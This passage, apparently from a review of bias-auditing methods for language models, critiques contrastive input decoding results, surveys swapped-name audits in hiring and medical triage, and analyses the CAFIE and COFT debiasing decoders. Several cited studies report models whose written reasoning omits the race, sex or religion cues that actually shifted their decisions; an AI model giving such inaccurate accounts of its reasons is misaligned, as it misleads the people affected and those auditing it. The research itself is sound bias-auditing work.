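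The experiment also uses only one sentence, about a software developer at a major tech company. That job has its own associations, and T5 might generate quite different reasons for a nurse or a bus driver. When the name is a woman's, the pronouns change too, so that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the name from the effect of "she".

### Counts that do not add up

At λ = 0, GPT-2's explanations for US men should be identical in all three comparisons, because the ten prompts are the same. They should also come in multiples of ten. T5's do: 90 "too short" and 10 "too nervous" each time. GPT-2's do not:

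| US men contrasted with | "was too fat" | "was a woman" | "was gay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| US women | 93 | 7 | not listed |
| Egyptian men | 91 | 5 | 3 |
| Mexican men | 94 | not listed | 3 |

Something other than the prompt must have influenced these answers. A small contrast left switched on would explain this, and so might rounding differences between runs if two words were almost tied. The practical effect is small, because the raters apparently counted all three explanations as biased, but the λ = 0 row for GPT-2 is not plain greedy decoding of ten fixed prompts.

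Some reported shares of biased explanations are also too high to match the printed counts. For GPT-2, with US men contrasted with Egyptian men at λ = 10, the listed biased explanations are "was too fat" (24) and "was gay" (10), which total 34. The list omits eight explanations. Even if all eight were biased, the share would be 0.42, but the reported share is 0.47. For the comparison with Mexican men, the same calculation gives at most 0.40, but the reported share is 0.55.

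T5's headline figure of 0.45 is also hard to reproduce. Of the 94 listed explanations, 21 are about an accent or appearance. To reach 45 out of 100, the raters would also have had to count "had an unresolved legal issue" (10), failing questions about the company's culture (8) and all six unlisted explanations. At λ = 50, the list covers only half of the explanations, so nobody can check the 0.36.

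Another discrepancy is that Yona and colleagues include "had an accent that made him look like an immigrant" among the common T5 explanations for Egyptian men, but it is missing from the lists for both strengths. Those lists include explanations that occurred only three times, so this one was probably rare. These discrepancies don't overturn the finding that accents appear in the explanations for Egyptian men and not for US men, but the exact shares deserve little weight.

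### No comparison within a group

Yona and colleagues report no contrast between two names from the same group. They could easily have run one, since their ten Egyptian names already form 90 ordered pairs. It would have been useful because T5's ordinary answers varied within the group, with the same explanation for eight of the Egyptian names and two different ones for the other two. Contrasting two Egyptian names might therefore also have produced an explanation involving an accent or a legal problem.

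Later work on the same GPT-2 model makes this gap more worrying. Yang and colleagues repeated an older study that used GPT2-large to decide whether to give pain medication, based on 50 patient descriptions. They varied the patient's race and sex to form eight groups and compared the probability of refusal for all 28 pairs of groups.

| What changed | Tests with a significant effect | After correction for multiple tests |
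|---|---|---|
| patient's race or sex | 13 of 28 | 5 of 28 |
| wording, by a similar amount | 28 of 28 | 18 of 28 |
| one irrelevant sentence added | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The irrelevant sentence was "This patient record has been reviewed." GPT2-large's output apparently changes after almost any edit to the input, so a different output after a name change is weak evidence of bias by itself.

This objection applies to some interview results more than others. The pain study measured one probability, which can change for any reason, while the interview study also shows what the model wrote. An irrelevant sentence is unlikely to make GPT-2 explain a rejection with "was a Muslim", and the model gave some version of that answer for nine out of ten Egyptian names. The objection is stronger for the T5 results, because mentions of accents are less frequent and could depend on particular names.

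### Measuring how much an edit matters

In their other experiment, Yona and colleagues used CID to compare kinds of edit. People expect a spelling mistake to affect a model less than a change of meaning does. To test this, the researchers used the measure described earlier, the smallest λ at which the two texts differ enough in meaning. They call it λ*:

$$\lambda^{*} = \min\left\{\lambda : \mathrm{sim}\big(x + \mathrm{CID}(x;x',\lambda),\; x + \mathrm{CID}(x';x,\lambda)\big) < \tau\right\}$$

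The plus sign joins the generated text to the original input. The function "sim" scores how similar two texts are in meaning, and τ is a threshold, which Yona and colleagues set to 0.85. They computed similarity with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers that a program can compare. If the two ordinary greedy texts already differ enough, λ* is zero. A high λ* means the edit has a weak effect.

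They tested seven kinds of edit on T5. These are their examples for the sentence "The boss told her she will not receive a promotion this year because":

| Kind of edit | Example |
|---|---|
| gender | "her she" becomes "him he" |
| spelling | "receive" becomes "recieve" |
| letter duplication | "year" becomes "yearr" |
| punctuation | a comma after "year" |
| synonym | "will not" becomes "won't" |
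| subtle change of meaning | "a promotion" becomes "another promotion" |
| significant change of meaning | "will not receive" becomes "will receive" |

To find synonyms and changes of meaning, the researchers hid parts of a sentence, used the language model BERT to generate replacements, and sorted the most likely ones by type. They wrote the spelling, punctuation and duplicated-letter edits by hand. Their main finding is that T5 is quite sensitive to some of these surface changes, which they call syntactic.

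If a stray comma or a doubled letter can shift T5's output substantially, a different name in the interview experiment might do so for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. The seven kinds of edit do not include a change of name. Measuring λ* for both name swaps and typing errors on the interview prompt would have made their effects comparable.

#### What λ* depends on

Like any crossover strength, λ* depends on how close the probabilities of the leading words are. Suppose an edit makes the top word 0.02 less probable after the original input than after the perturbed one, and makes another word 0.02 more probable. If their original probabilities are 0.40 and 0.38, the second word overtakes the first at a λ of about 1.3. If they are 0.60 and 0.10, this takes a λ of about 45, even though the edit changed the probabilities by the same amount.

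λ* also depends on the threshold and the similarity model. At a threshold of 0.95, small changes in wording would stop the search, so every λ* would stay the same or fall. A different similarity model could rank the edits differently, because it might score "was not qualified" and "failed the exam" as similar where Sentence-BERT scores them as dissimilar.

The formula also attaches both generated texts to the original input. This shared beginning makes the complete texts more alike, so a long prompt followed by a short explanation will tend to have a higher λ* than a short prompt followed by the same explanation. For some edits, attaching the original input also creates a mismatch. When the edit changes "she" to "he", a text that begins with "he" follows a sentence about a woman. When the edit changes a refused promotion to a granted one, a reason for getting the promotion follows the refusal.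 The similarity score may then drop because of the mismatch as well as the edit's effect on the model.

Yona and colleagues checked that average similarity falls as λ rises, using 100 perturbations of the interview prompt. For a single pair of inputs, similarity could still dip below 0.85 and rise again, and λ* would not reflect the later rise.

### Few later uses

Few later works appear to use CID, and no replication of either experiment is known. The clearest mention is a sentence by O'Brien and Lewis, who cite CID as a way to identify bias but do not test it. Several later works pursue the same idea or aim with other methods.

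A few months later, Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023) proposed a very similar contrast in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, without mentioning CID in their review of related work. Translation models sometimes produce text that has little to do with the source sentence. Such text should be about as likely after any other source sentence, so they also ran the model on a random one and scored each token by $p(w) - \lambda\,p'(w)$. With Ahmed and John as the two inputs, this rule would pick "nervous" for $\lambda$ up to 0.83, "late" between 0.83 and 0.86, and "accent" above 0.86.

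Sennrich and colleagues also contrasted the correct target language with wrong ones. Together, the two contrasts cut one model's share of very poor translations from 7.3% to 1.2% across 57 language pairs. They were interested in using contrastive inputs to counter bias, but warned that some inputs could increase it.

In *Making LVLMs Look Twice*, Manevich and Tsarfaty (2025) contrasted pairs of similar pictures, using a different formula from CID's. When the question is whether a banana is ripe, they recommend contrasting an unripe banana with a ripe one, because a picture of a bus would provide no useful signal. On a benchmark that requires correct answers to two questions about each of two similar pictures, the contrast raised one model's score from 28.2% to 56.1%.

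For auditing, the closest successor is TreeTracer, a visual tool by Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Unsaid*. It does not change the decoding. In their case studies, it samples 15 texts for each of 15 names or other words per group and merges them into a diagram of branching sentences. For each word in the diagram, it then computes the average probability over all the names in group A and over all those in group B, and reports

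$$R = \frac{P_A}{P_A + P_B}$$

In the earlier interview example, with one name per group, "accent" would score 0.83, "late" 0.50 and "nervous" 0.49. The score for "late" shows that the word doesn't distinguish Ahmed from John, yet CID outputs it at λ = 20. Averaging over names also makes the result less dependent on any single unusual name. However, because the score is a ratio, a word with probabilities of 0.0005 and 0.0001 would also get 0.83. The diagram includes only words that came up in the samples.

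*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) takes another approach. A model writes fictional census records, then the researchers change a person's sex or race, regenerate the rest of the record, and compare the two versions. Men and women in the original records had the same median income, so comparing the medians could not have revealed an effect of sex.

Yona and colleagues also suggested that CID might help developers understand what a change to a prompt does, but they did not test this. *What's the Difference?* (2025) addresses that need with a method that searches two collections of finished texts for words and phrases that are more common in one of them. Its tests include stories about doctors, where men make up half the doctors in one collection and 60% to 90% in the other. Methods like this can be used with closed models because they don't need access to token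 probabilities.

### When CID finds nothing

Yona and colleagues warn that finding no bias does not prove fairness, and this applies to their own results too. At λ = 50, the share of GPT-2's explanations for US men that are biased is zero when the contrast is with Egyptian men. An auditor who relied on that figure would have passed the model, even though its ordinary explanation for about nine in ten of the same men was that they were too fat.

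## Testing current models by swapping inputs and comparing ordinary outputs

Researchers studying how current models treat different groups usually leave the decoder unchanged and run a swapped-input audit. They test whether a model's ordinary answers to the two versions of an input differ by more than chance would explain.

### The procedure

Most audits follow these steps:

1. Write a template, such as a job application, with a slot for the group marker.
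2. Fill the slot in two ways to make a pair of inputs, and repeat this with many different applications.
3. Collect ordinary answers to both versions. If the model samples its answers, collect several for each input, and send some inputs twice unchanged to measure how much the answers vary by themselves.
4. Score each answer. A yes-or-no decision needs no further work, but free text needs a human rater or a second model.
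5. Compare the scores within each pair, using a paired statistical test.
6. If the audit makes several comparisons, tighten the threshold for significance.

Suppose a tester sends a model 200 job applications, each once under the name Ahmed and once under the name John, and asks whether to invite the candidate to an interview. These numbers are invented:

| | John invited | John rejected |
|---|---|---|
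| Ahmed invited | 90 | 9 |
| Ahmed rejected | 21 | 80 |

The model invites John 111 times and Ahmed 99 times, a gap of 6 percentage points. In 170 pairs both men get the same decision, so those pairs say nothing about who is favoured. McNemar's test checks whether the other 30 pairs split more unevenly than coin tosses would. With $b = 21$ pairs favouring John and $c = 9$ favouring Ahmed,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{11^2}{30} \approx 4.03$$

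If the model treated the two names alike, a value above 3.84 would come up about 5% of the time, so this result is barely significant. If the tester had compared four groups, there would be six pairs to test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.8%, and the result for Ahmed and John would no longer be significant. The correction reduces false alarms but also misses some real differences.

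The flip rate, the share of pairs with different decisions, is 15% here. It would still be 15% if the 30 differing pairs split evenly and the gap were zero, so a high flip rate does not by itself show that a model favours anyone. In Young and Matthews's emergency-room audit of 9,346 pairs of cases, Nemotron-3-Super changed its urgency rating in 43.8% of pairs when the patient's sex changed. But it was only slightly more likely to underrate the urgency of men's cases than women's. GPT-4.1-Nano had the lowest flip rate of the five models, at 9.9%.

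*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) audits simulated survey respondents. It measures effect size by dividing the average shift after a swap by how much the shift varies between respondents. With 100 respondents, random variation between runs alone produces a value of about 0.09. The measure can also make a trivial effect look huge, because the divisor is almost zero when a swap moves everybody by the same tiny amount. The audit therefore also compares each shift with the spread of answers among 263 real people.

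### Hiring

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied this design to fourteen models. They built 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real US job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether to offer a candidate a phone interview. A second set of pairs compared men with women.

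The table shows the gap in callback rates for five of the models, in percentage points. A positive number means that White or male candidates had the higher callback rate, and numbers in brackets are not significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | (−0.18) |
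| Gemini-2.5-flash | (−0.37) | (−0.03) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured the White candidate in 953 of the pairs where its decisions differed and the Black candidate in 443. The formula above gives a χ² of about 186, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The gap is larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large US companies. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White candidates. Several favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap overall, favouring women by 5.80 points.

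Gao and colleagues suggest that newer training methods first reversed the bias and then brought it closer to zero. That may be right, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 in the audit, and they did not compare training methods directly. The panel also ends in April 2026, before the GPT-6 models came out.

A bigger limitation is that each prompt contained only a job title, an employer, a place, a date and a short profile, and added detail can greatly change the result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no racial gap when they used real résumés and simple prompts that told the model not to discriminate. When they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. With Meta's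 description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

Removing the language about diversity from Meta's text, the obvious suspected cause, left the gaps about as large. Asking the models to reason briefly before deciding made the gaps disappear, but they returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. No one could have predicted this pattern from the simple prompts, so a company that wants to know how its screening tool behaves has to audit the prompt it actually uses. The small gaps Gao and colleagues found may be larger in practice.

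### Medical advice

A fair model may sometimes have to give men and women different medical answers, which makes the scoring harder. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, described the same two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to three models, varying only the patient's age and sex. Each model answered each version 30 times. For 25-year-olds, the share of answers that recommended the emergency room was as follows:

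| Model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.3% | 0% |

None of the models showed a gap for 65-year-olds. Diagnosis seems to explain the pattern. The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, raised pressure in the skull with no known cause, and were more likely to suggest a tumour or other mass in men. The condition is several times more common in women, especially those of childbearing age, so a difference in diagnosis is defensible. Wong objects to the difference in urgency, because the condition can permanently damage sight and these symptoms need prompt investigation whatever the cause. The models' severity ratings were similar for both sexes, so an auditor who looked only at those ratings would have missed the problem.

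Wong tested only one set of symptoms. Thirty answers to one prompt show that a model responds consistently to that prompt, but not how it would respond to chest pain or a broken wrist. Many of the answers that sent women to a doctor's appointment also called for urgent evaluation, so the choice between three fixed categories probably exaggerates the gap. The result for Gemini is statistically weaker than the others. Its p-value of 0.011 is below the threshold Wong used to correct for three comparisons, but the study makes nine comparisons across the three models, which would lower the threshold to 0.0056. The gaps for Claude and GPT are large enough to easily pass the stricter threshold.

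Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a consumer product instead of a bare model. They wrote 60 case descriptions, varied each in 16 ways and collected 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients, but the researchers found no significant effect of race or sex.

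This is weak evidence of fairness, as they acknowledge, because the data are compatible with anything from an 8-point gap against White patients to a 14-point gap against Black patients. That range includes every racial gap that Gao and colleagues found in hiring. Small samples can also suggest bias where there may be none. In one case of a diabetic emergency, the product underrated the urgency in four of eight responses about a Black patient and one of eight about a White patient, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time.

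Another team at the same medical school collected much more data. It gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and obtained more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients with the same symptoms. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. These differences appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple tests.

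### Names in ordinary conversations

Chatbots also have access to some users' names, and most of their conversations involve no decision about a person. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* studied this setting by comparing how six of the company's models answered identical requests from users with different names. The comparison covered 66 tasks, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. A second language model described how the answers differed.

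OpenAI found no difference in overall quality, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT is judging you based on your name* quotes its conclusion that less than 1% of the name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. That is a percentage of the differences between answers, not the percentage of users who receive a stereotyped reply. It also depends on the model that did the scoring, whose ratings closely matched those of human raters on gender. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* reports poorer agreement on some kinds of racial bias, so the result is less certain for race.

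The researchers also found that reinforcement learning after the main training considerably reduced these biases. Demir and colleagues observed a wider gap in answer quality after such training, but both findings can be true, because a model can use fewer stereotypes and still give one group less helpful answers.

Of these audits, OpenAI's comes closest to everyday use because it draws on real chats, though the company was evaluating its own products. OpenAI notes in *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* that the study focused on English text and common US names, and that information other than a name probably affects fairness too.

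### Searching for biases that nobody listed

In all of the audits above, the researchers chose the groups in advance. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this choice and looked specifically for biases that a model's written reasoning does not mention.

Their program gives a language model 30 sample inputs for a task, such as loan applications, and has it propose features that might sway the decision. It then creates two versions of each input, one with the feature added or strengthened and one with it removed. Another model checks whether the versions differ in anything else, and this check eliminated 42% of the proposed features. The program sends the remaining pairs to the model under test in growing batches and applies McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction. It stops early if the answer is already clear or a significant result has become very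 unlikely. A feature counts as an unstated bias if it significantly shifts the decisions and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), the program found 52 unstated biases, with effects of 1.5 to 6 points. All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic ones favoured minority applicants. Researchers would probably not have thought to test for some of the others. QwQ-32B preferred candidates who spoke Spanish for a job that did not require it, and two Gemma models preferred loan applications written in a formal tone. However, the total of 52 overstates the variety, because different ways of testing the same thing, such as changing a pronoun and changing a first name, count as separate biases.

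In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications with identical finances but different statements about religion. It rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion as a factor. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

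To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to be biased in 40 different ways, and the program detected 34 of them. However, it can find only biases that the first model proposes. Its rewriting can also change more than intended. When the program shortened résumés to test for a preference for length, it also removed achievements, so a model that preferred the longer version might have been responding to the candidate's achievements. The automatic check caught that problem but may miss subtler ones.

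### When a model reasons before answering

Swapping the marker can change a model's written reasoning, its answer or both. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models with reasoning switched on and off. They turned records from datasets about income, reoffending and credit into short profiles, swapped each person's sex or race, and compared the models' yes-or-no predictions.

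| 41,404 pairs in total | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| different answers with reasoning off | 688 |
| different answers with reasoning on | 3,576 |
| differences that reasoning resolved | 620 |
| differences that reasoning created | 3,508 |

Reasoning raised the flip rate about fivefold. It resolved 90% of the existing differences and created new ones in only 8.6% of the pairs that had agreed, but the total rose because nearly sixty times as many pairs had agreed as had differed. The new differences favoured one group in 1,638 pairs and the other in 1,870, so much of the effect could be general instability. A harmless rewording of the same profiles would be a useful comparison. Gaps between group averages changed little, moving by at most 3.5 points and shrinking as often as they grew.

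Pan and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at ten points and forced the model to answer immediately. In the pairs where a new difference appeared, one version usually kept its initial answer while the other gradually moved to the opposite one. The two versions' probabilities of "yes" differed by 0.024 on average before any reasoning and by 0.835 at the end. A tester who applied CID to the immediate answer would have seen little sign of this, because there was almost no difference to amplify.

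Other studies disagree about whether reasoning helps. Young and Matthews found that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the flip rate in four of five models and made all five agree less with human triage ratings. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that reasoning made five leading models more consistent when the people in a moral dilemma belonged to different groups, and *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* suggests that step-by-step prompts may reduce bias. These studies used different models, tasks and measures, so their results need not agree. An auditor should test a model with the reasoning setting its users will have. Gao and colleagues switched reasoning off for the GPT-5 models, so their result for GPT-5.4-mini may not hold when reasoning is on.

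Comparing a model's answers can reveal bias that its written reasoning does not. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. The model's reasoning never acknowledged either one. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) annotated 257 chains of reasoning about gender. Some were logically sound but ended in a biased answer, and in others the final answer contradicted the reasoning.

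The reverse also happens. Grok 4.1 Fast often speculates about an applicant's background, and in one loan case it called this "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Of 30 biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found in the other six models, 17 had no significant effect on Grok's decisions. An auditor who searched its reasoning for mentions of race would have suspected more bias than the decisions showed. Auditors cannot search the full reasoning of some commercial models, because the company releases only a summary.

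### How ordinary audits compare with CID

The clearest advantage of an ordinary audit is that it requires less access to the model. It works on commercial models whose companies withhold token probabilities, and it can test a finished product, including any hidden instructions and filters the company has added.

The comparison between CID and sampling is less one-sided for rare outputs. In the earlier interview example, the model gives "accent" as the reason with a probability of 0.05 for Ahmed and 0.01 for John. A tester would need to sample about 280 answers for each name to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. CID produces the word after one run of the model on each prompt if λ is above 44.8. Sampling works better for the slur in the earlier example, which appears in about one in a thousand answers about one group. Detecting the difference by sampling would take roughly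 8,000 answers for each group, which is feasible when the answers are short. CID would almost certainly never output the slur.

Ordinary outputs also show what users see, which CID's outputs may not. If a service uses greedy decoding, everyone who sends the interview prompt gets "nervous", whichever name it contains. If the service samples from only the two most probable tokens, "accent" still never appears. T5's remarks about accents were missing from its greedy answers, so users might never see them either.

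Such findings still matter, partly because a large service that samples from the full distribution will give even unlikely answers to many people. Arcuschin and colleagues make the same point about decisions, where a shift of 3 to 5 points could affect tens of thousands of people.

The other reason is that real prompts vary. If the job involved phoning customers, the probability of "accent" might rise from 0.05 to 0.45, and the word would then appear even with greedy decoding. Karvonen and Marks saw a similar effect when a company description turned a negligible gap into a large one. CID might give early warning of such cases, but it cannot identify which change of context would make a bias appear in ordinary outputs, or show that any would. Nobody seems to have tested whether the biases it finds in one prompt later appear in others.

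CID is usually cheaper to run. Comparing two groups of ten names, as described earlier, takes 8,000 runs of a small model and produces 400 short texts, which one person can read. Gao and colleagues needed 48,048 answers from each model for race alone, although each answer was a single word. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues cost about $5,043, or $97 for each bias it found, and most of that paid for some 2.3 million answers to the altered inputs. However, Wong's audit needed only 630 answers because the gaps were so large.

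A tester with limited money could first use CID on an open-weight model to find candidates such as "accent". The tester could then count how often the deployed product's ordinary answers mention an accent, using many names and job descriptions. The tester could also add the candidates to the program by Arcuschin and colleagues, which accepts features that people propose. The deployed model may not share the open model's associations, in which case the count should show no difference between the groups.

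## Reducing bias by pulling predictions together

After an audit finds a difference between groups, a developer can try to correct it as the model generates text. An equalising method runs the model on two inputs at each step, as CID does, but uses the difference between $p$ and $p'$ to make the predictions more alike.

The simplest such method is to average the two distributions. In the interview example, the average gives "nervous" a probability of 0.41, "late" 0.30 and "accent" 0.03, whether the prompt mentions Ahmed or John. The next-word predictions for the two men are then identical, and they stay identical as long as the continuations are the same. The published methods use more complex rules, some of which can widen the gap between the groups.

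### CAFIE: reweighting each word

CAFIE, the 2023 method that swaps group words using lists, starts from the difference $\Delta(w) = p(w) - p'(w)$, where $p$ follows the user's prompt and $p'$ follows the swapped version. It multiplies each probability by a weight:

$$W(w) = \tanh(-\lambda\Delta(w)) + 1$$

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the weight lies between 0 and 2. A word that is more likely for the group in the prompt loses probability, and a word that is less likely gains it. With several swapped prompts, CAFIE averages the results and gives slightly more influence to the prompts that differ more. For example, two prompts with differences of 0.10 and 0.01 get 52% and 48% of the influence.

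CAFIE then mixes the reweighted scores with the original distribution so that the text still fits the prompt:

$$\tilde{p}(w) \propto \alpha\,W(w)\,p(w) + (1-\alpha)\,p(w)$$

Banerjee and colleagues set the mixture weight α to 0.99 and CAFIE's λ to about 1,000. They chose such a large λ because GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so many words have probabilities of around 0.001. With a small λ, differences between such small probabilities would barely change the weights.

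The most likely next words have much higher probabilities than that. For them, λ = 1,000 pushes scores close to one of two extremes. A difference of only 0.002 already cuts a word's score by 95%, or nearly doubles it if the word was less likely for the group in the prompt. The table shows the results when CAFIE processes the Ahmed prompt with John as the counterpart, and vice versa. The last row is assumed to consist of many rare words whose individual probabilities hardly differ between the two prompts.

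| Next token | Ahmed, before | John, before | Ahmed, after | John, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nervous | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| late | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| accent | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.03 |
| all others together | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.45 |

"Nervous" was 0.02 less likely for Ahmed than for John, so CAFIE nearly doubles its score for Ahmed and cuts its score for John by 99%. The word is now 58 percentage points more likely for Ahmed. "Accent", which was more likely for Ahmed, is now about 90 times as likely for John. "Late" was equally likely for both men but is now more than twice as likely for John, because rescaling spreads the probability that "nervous" lost over the remaining words. Greedy decoding gave both men the same answer before CAFIE, but it now gives "nervous" for Ahmed and "late" for John.

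The cause is that CAFIE corrects both prompts without taking account of how far the other one moves. To find the strength at which a word's two scores meet, ignore the 1% of the original distribution and the final rescaling, and set $p(1-\tanh(\lambda\Delta))$ equal to $p'(1+\tanh(\lambda\Delta))$. The solution is

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(p/p')}{2\,(p-p')}$$

The gap shrinks when λ is below this value and reverses when λ is above it. No single λ suits both common and rare words. The right value is 1.2 for "nervous", 20 for "accent", and about 690 for a word with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0005, so Banerjee and colleagues' setting is roughly right for words that rare.

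#### What the benchmarks found

Banerjee and colleagues tested CAFIE on StereoSet. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, where ICAT again combines the stereotype score with the language score:

| Method | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | Language score | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary decoding | 63.93 | 91.77 | 66.21 |
| instruction to be fair | 63.83 | 93.15 | 67.38 |
| Self-Debias, race prompt | 59.44 | 88.46 | 71.76 |
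| CAFIE | 58.03 | 87.31 | 73.28 |

CAFIE moves the stereotype score about 42% of the way to 50 but lowers the language score by 4.5 points. It beats the best version of Self-Debias by 1.4 points on stereotypes, but its language score is 1.2 points lower. On the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, CAFIE reaches a better stereotype score of 56.67, but the language score drops by 8.3 points.

CAFIE sometimes clearly improves the output. GPT-2-style continuations of "Naturally, people in Kenya are more" began with "likely to be killed by their own family members". With CAFIE, the continuation was about Kenyans being more concerned than in the 1970s about a threat to the environment.

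A rule that reverses gaps between groups can still improve a stereotype score, because StereoSet checks which of two words the model prefers after a given prompt and doesn't compare the predictions for two groups. A rule that makes words typical of the group in the prompt less likely will tend to lower the score, even if it overcorrects. One of Banerjee and colleagues' ablations fits this explanation. When they replaced the tanh weights with a plain average of the distributions, which makes the groups almost exactly equal, the ICAT for gender was only 65.52, compared with 77.32 for tanh.

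The same ICAT score also depends heavily on the mixture weight α. It is 69.24 at α = 0.9, peaks at α = 0.99, and falls to 61.47 at α = 1, close to the unmodified model's 60.13. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the fall to lost context. The switch-like weights are a likely reason, because without the 1% of the original distribution that α = 0.99 keeps in the mixture, CAFIE removes many sensible words entirely.

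Some published scores show overshooting. On CrowS-Pairs, which also has an ideal score of 50, Pythia's gender score was 63.40 under ordinary decoding and 43.89 with CAFIE. The model is closer to 50 than before, but it now rates the less stereotyped sentence as more likely more often than not. BOLD compares groups more directly, by measuring how much the sentiment of generated text varies between them. On GPT-2 Large, CAFIE lowered that variation from 0.34 to 0.29, while telling the model to be fair lowered it to 0.30.

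Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found smaller benefits when they retested CAFIE in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*. They ran it with its official code and settings and compared it with their own method.

| Model | Stereotype score, ordinary | CAFIE | Self-Debias | Language points lost, CAFIE | Self-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 64.26 | 61.38 | 61.08 | 3.02 | 3.27 |
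| Mistral-7B | 65.19 | 63.89 | 54.49 | 5.43 | 32.97 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.69 | 64.37 | 57.45 | 5.11 | 35.82 |

On GPT-2 Large, CAFIE's improvement was about half of what Banerjee and colleagues had reported, and Self-Debias did slightly better. Self-Debias appears much stronger on the two larger models, but it lowered Llama 3's language score (last column) to about 58, where random guessing would score 50. CAFIE pushed the CrowS-Pairs gender scores of both larger models past the ideal, to about 42 or 43.

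Liu and colleagues change the model instead of the decoding. They train it to forget stereotyped sentences and retain their opposites, and swap the two sets whenever the stereotype score drops below 50. This brought Llama 3's stereotype score to 51.71 with almost no loss of language ability. The comparison gives retraining an advantage, because the method learned from other StereoSet sentences and used the same score to decide when to swap the sets. Still, the method reached 49.62 for gender on CrowS-Pairs, which it had not trained on, and a retrained model doesn't need a second run for every token.

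### COFT: moving both groups towards a masked prompt

COFT, which Fayyazi and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids reversals by giving both groups the same target. The second input is the prompt with the group word masked. At each step COFT blends the logits of the original prompt, $z$, with those of the masked prompt, $z_m$:

$$\hat{z}(w) = (1-\lambda)\,z(w) + \lambda\,z_m(w)$$

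COFT's λ runs from 0 to 1. If $m$ is the distribution after the masked prompt, the blended probabilities are

$$\hat{p}(w) \propto p(w)^{1-\lambda}\,m(w)^{\lambda}$$

This blend is the ratio rule from contrastive decoding with a negative strength. Existing code for $p\,(p/p')^{\beta}$ can reproduce it with the masked prompt as the second input and β set to −0.6.

#### How much of the gap remains

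Suppose the Ahmed and John prompts become the same text once COFT has masked the names. Both then have the same masked distribution $m$. For Ahmed, the blend changes the log-odds between any two words $u$ and $v$ as follows:

$$\log\frac{\hat{p}_A(u)}{\hat{p}_A(v)} = (1-\lambda)\log\frac{p_A(u)}{p_A(v)} + \lambda\log\frac{m(u)}{m(v)}$$

The equation for John has the same last term. Subtracting one equation from the other removes that term and leaves

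$$\text{gap after blending} = (1-\lambda) \times \text{gap before blending}$$

In the interview example, the odds of "accent" against "late" are five times as high for Ahmed as for John. Blending with λ = 0.6, the value Fayyazi and colleagues use for most models, reduces this ratio to $5^{0.4}$, or about 1.9. The ratio can never fall below 1, so blending cannot reverse the gap. The next table uses invented probabilities for the masked prompt.

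| Next token | Masked prompt | Ahmed, after | John, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| nervous | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| late | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| accent | 0.02 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| all others together | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

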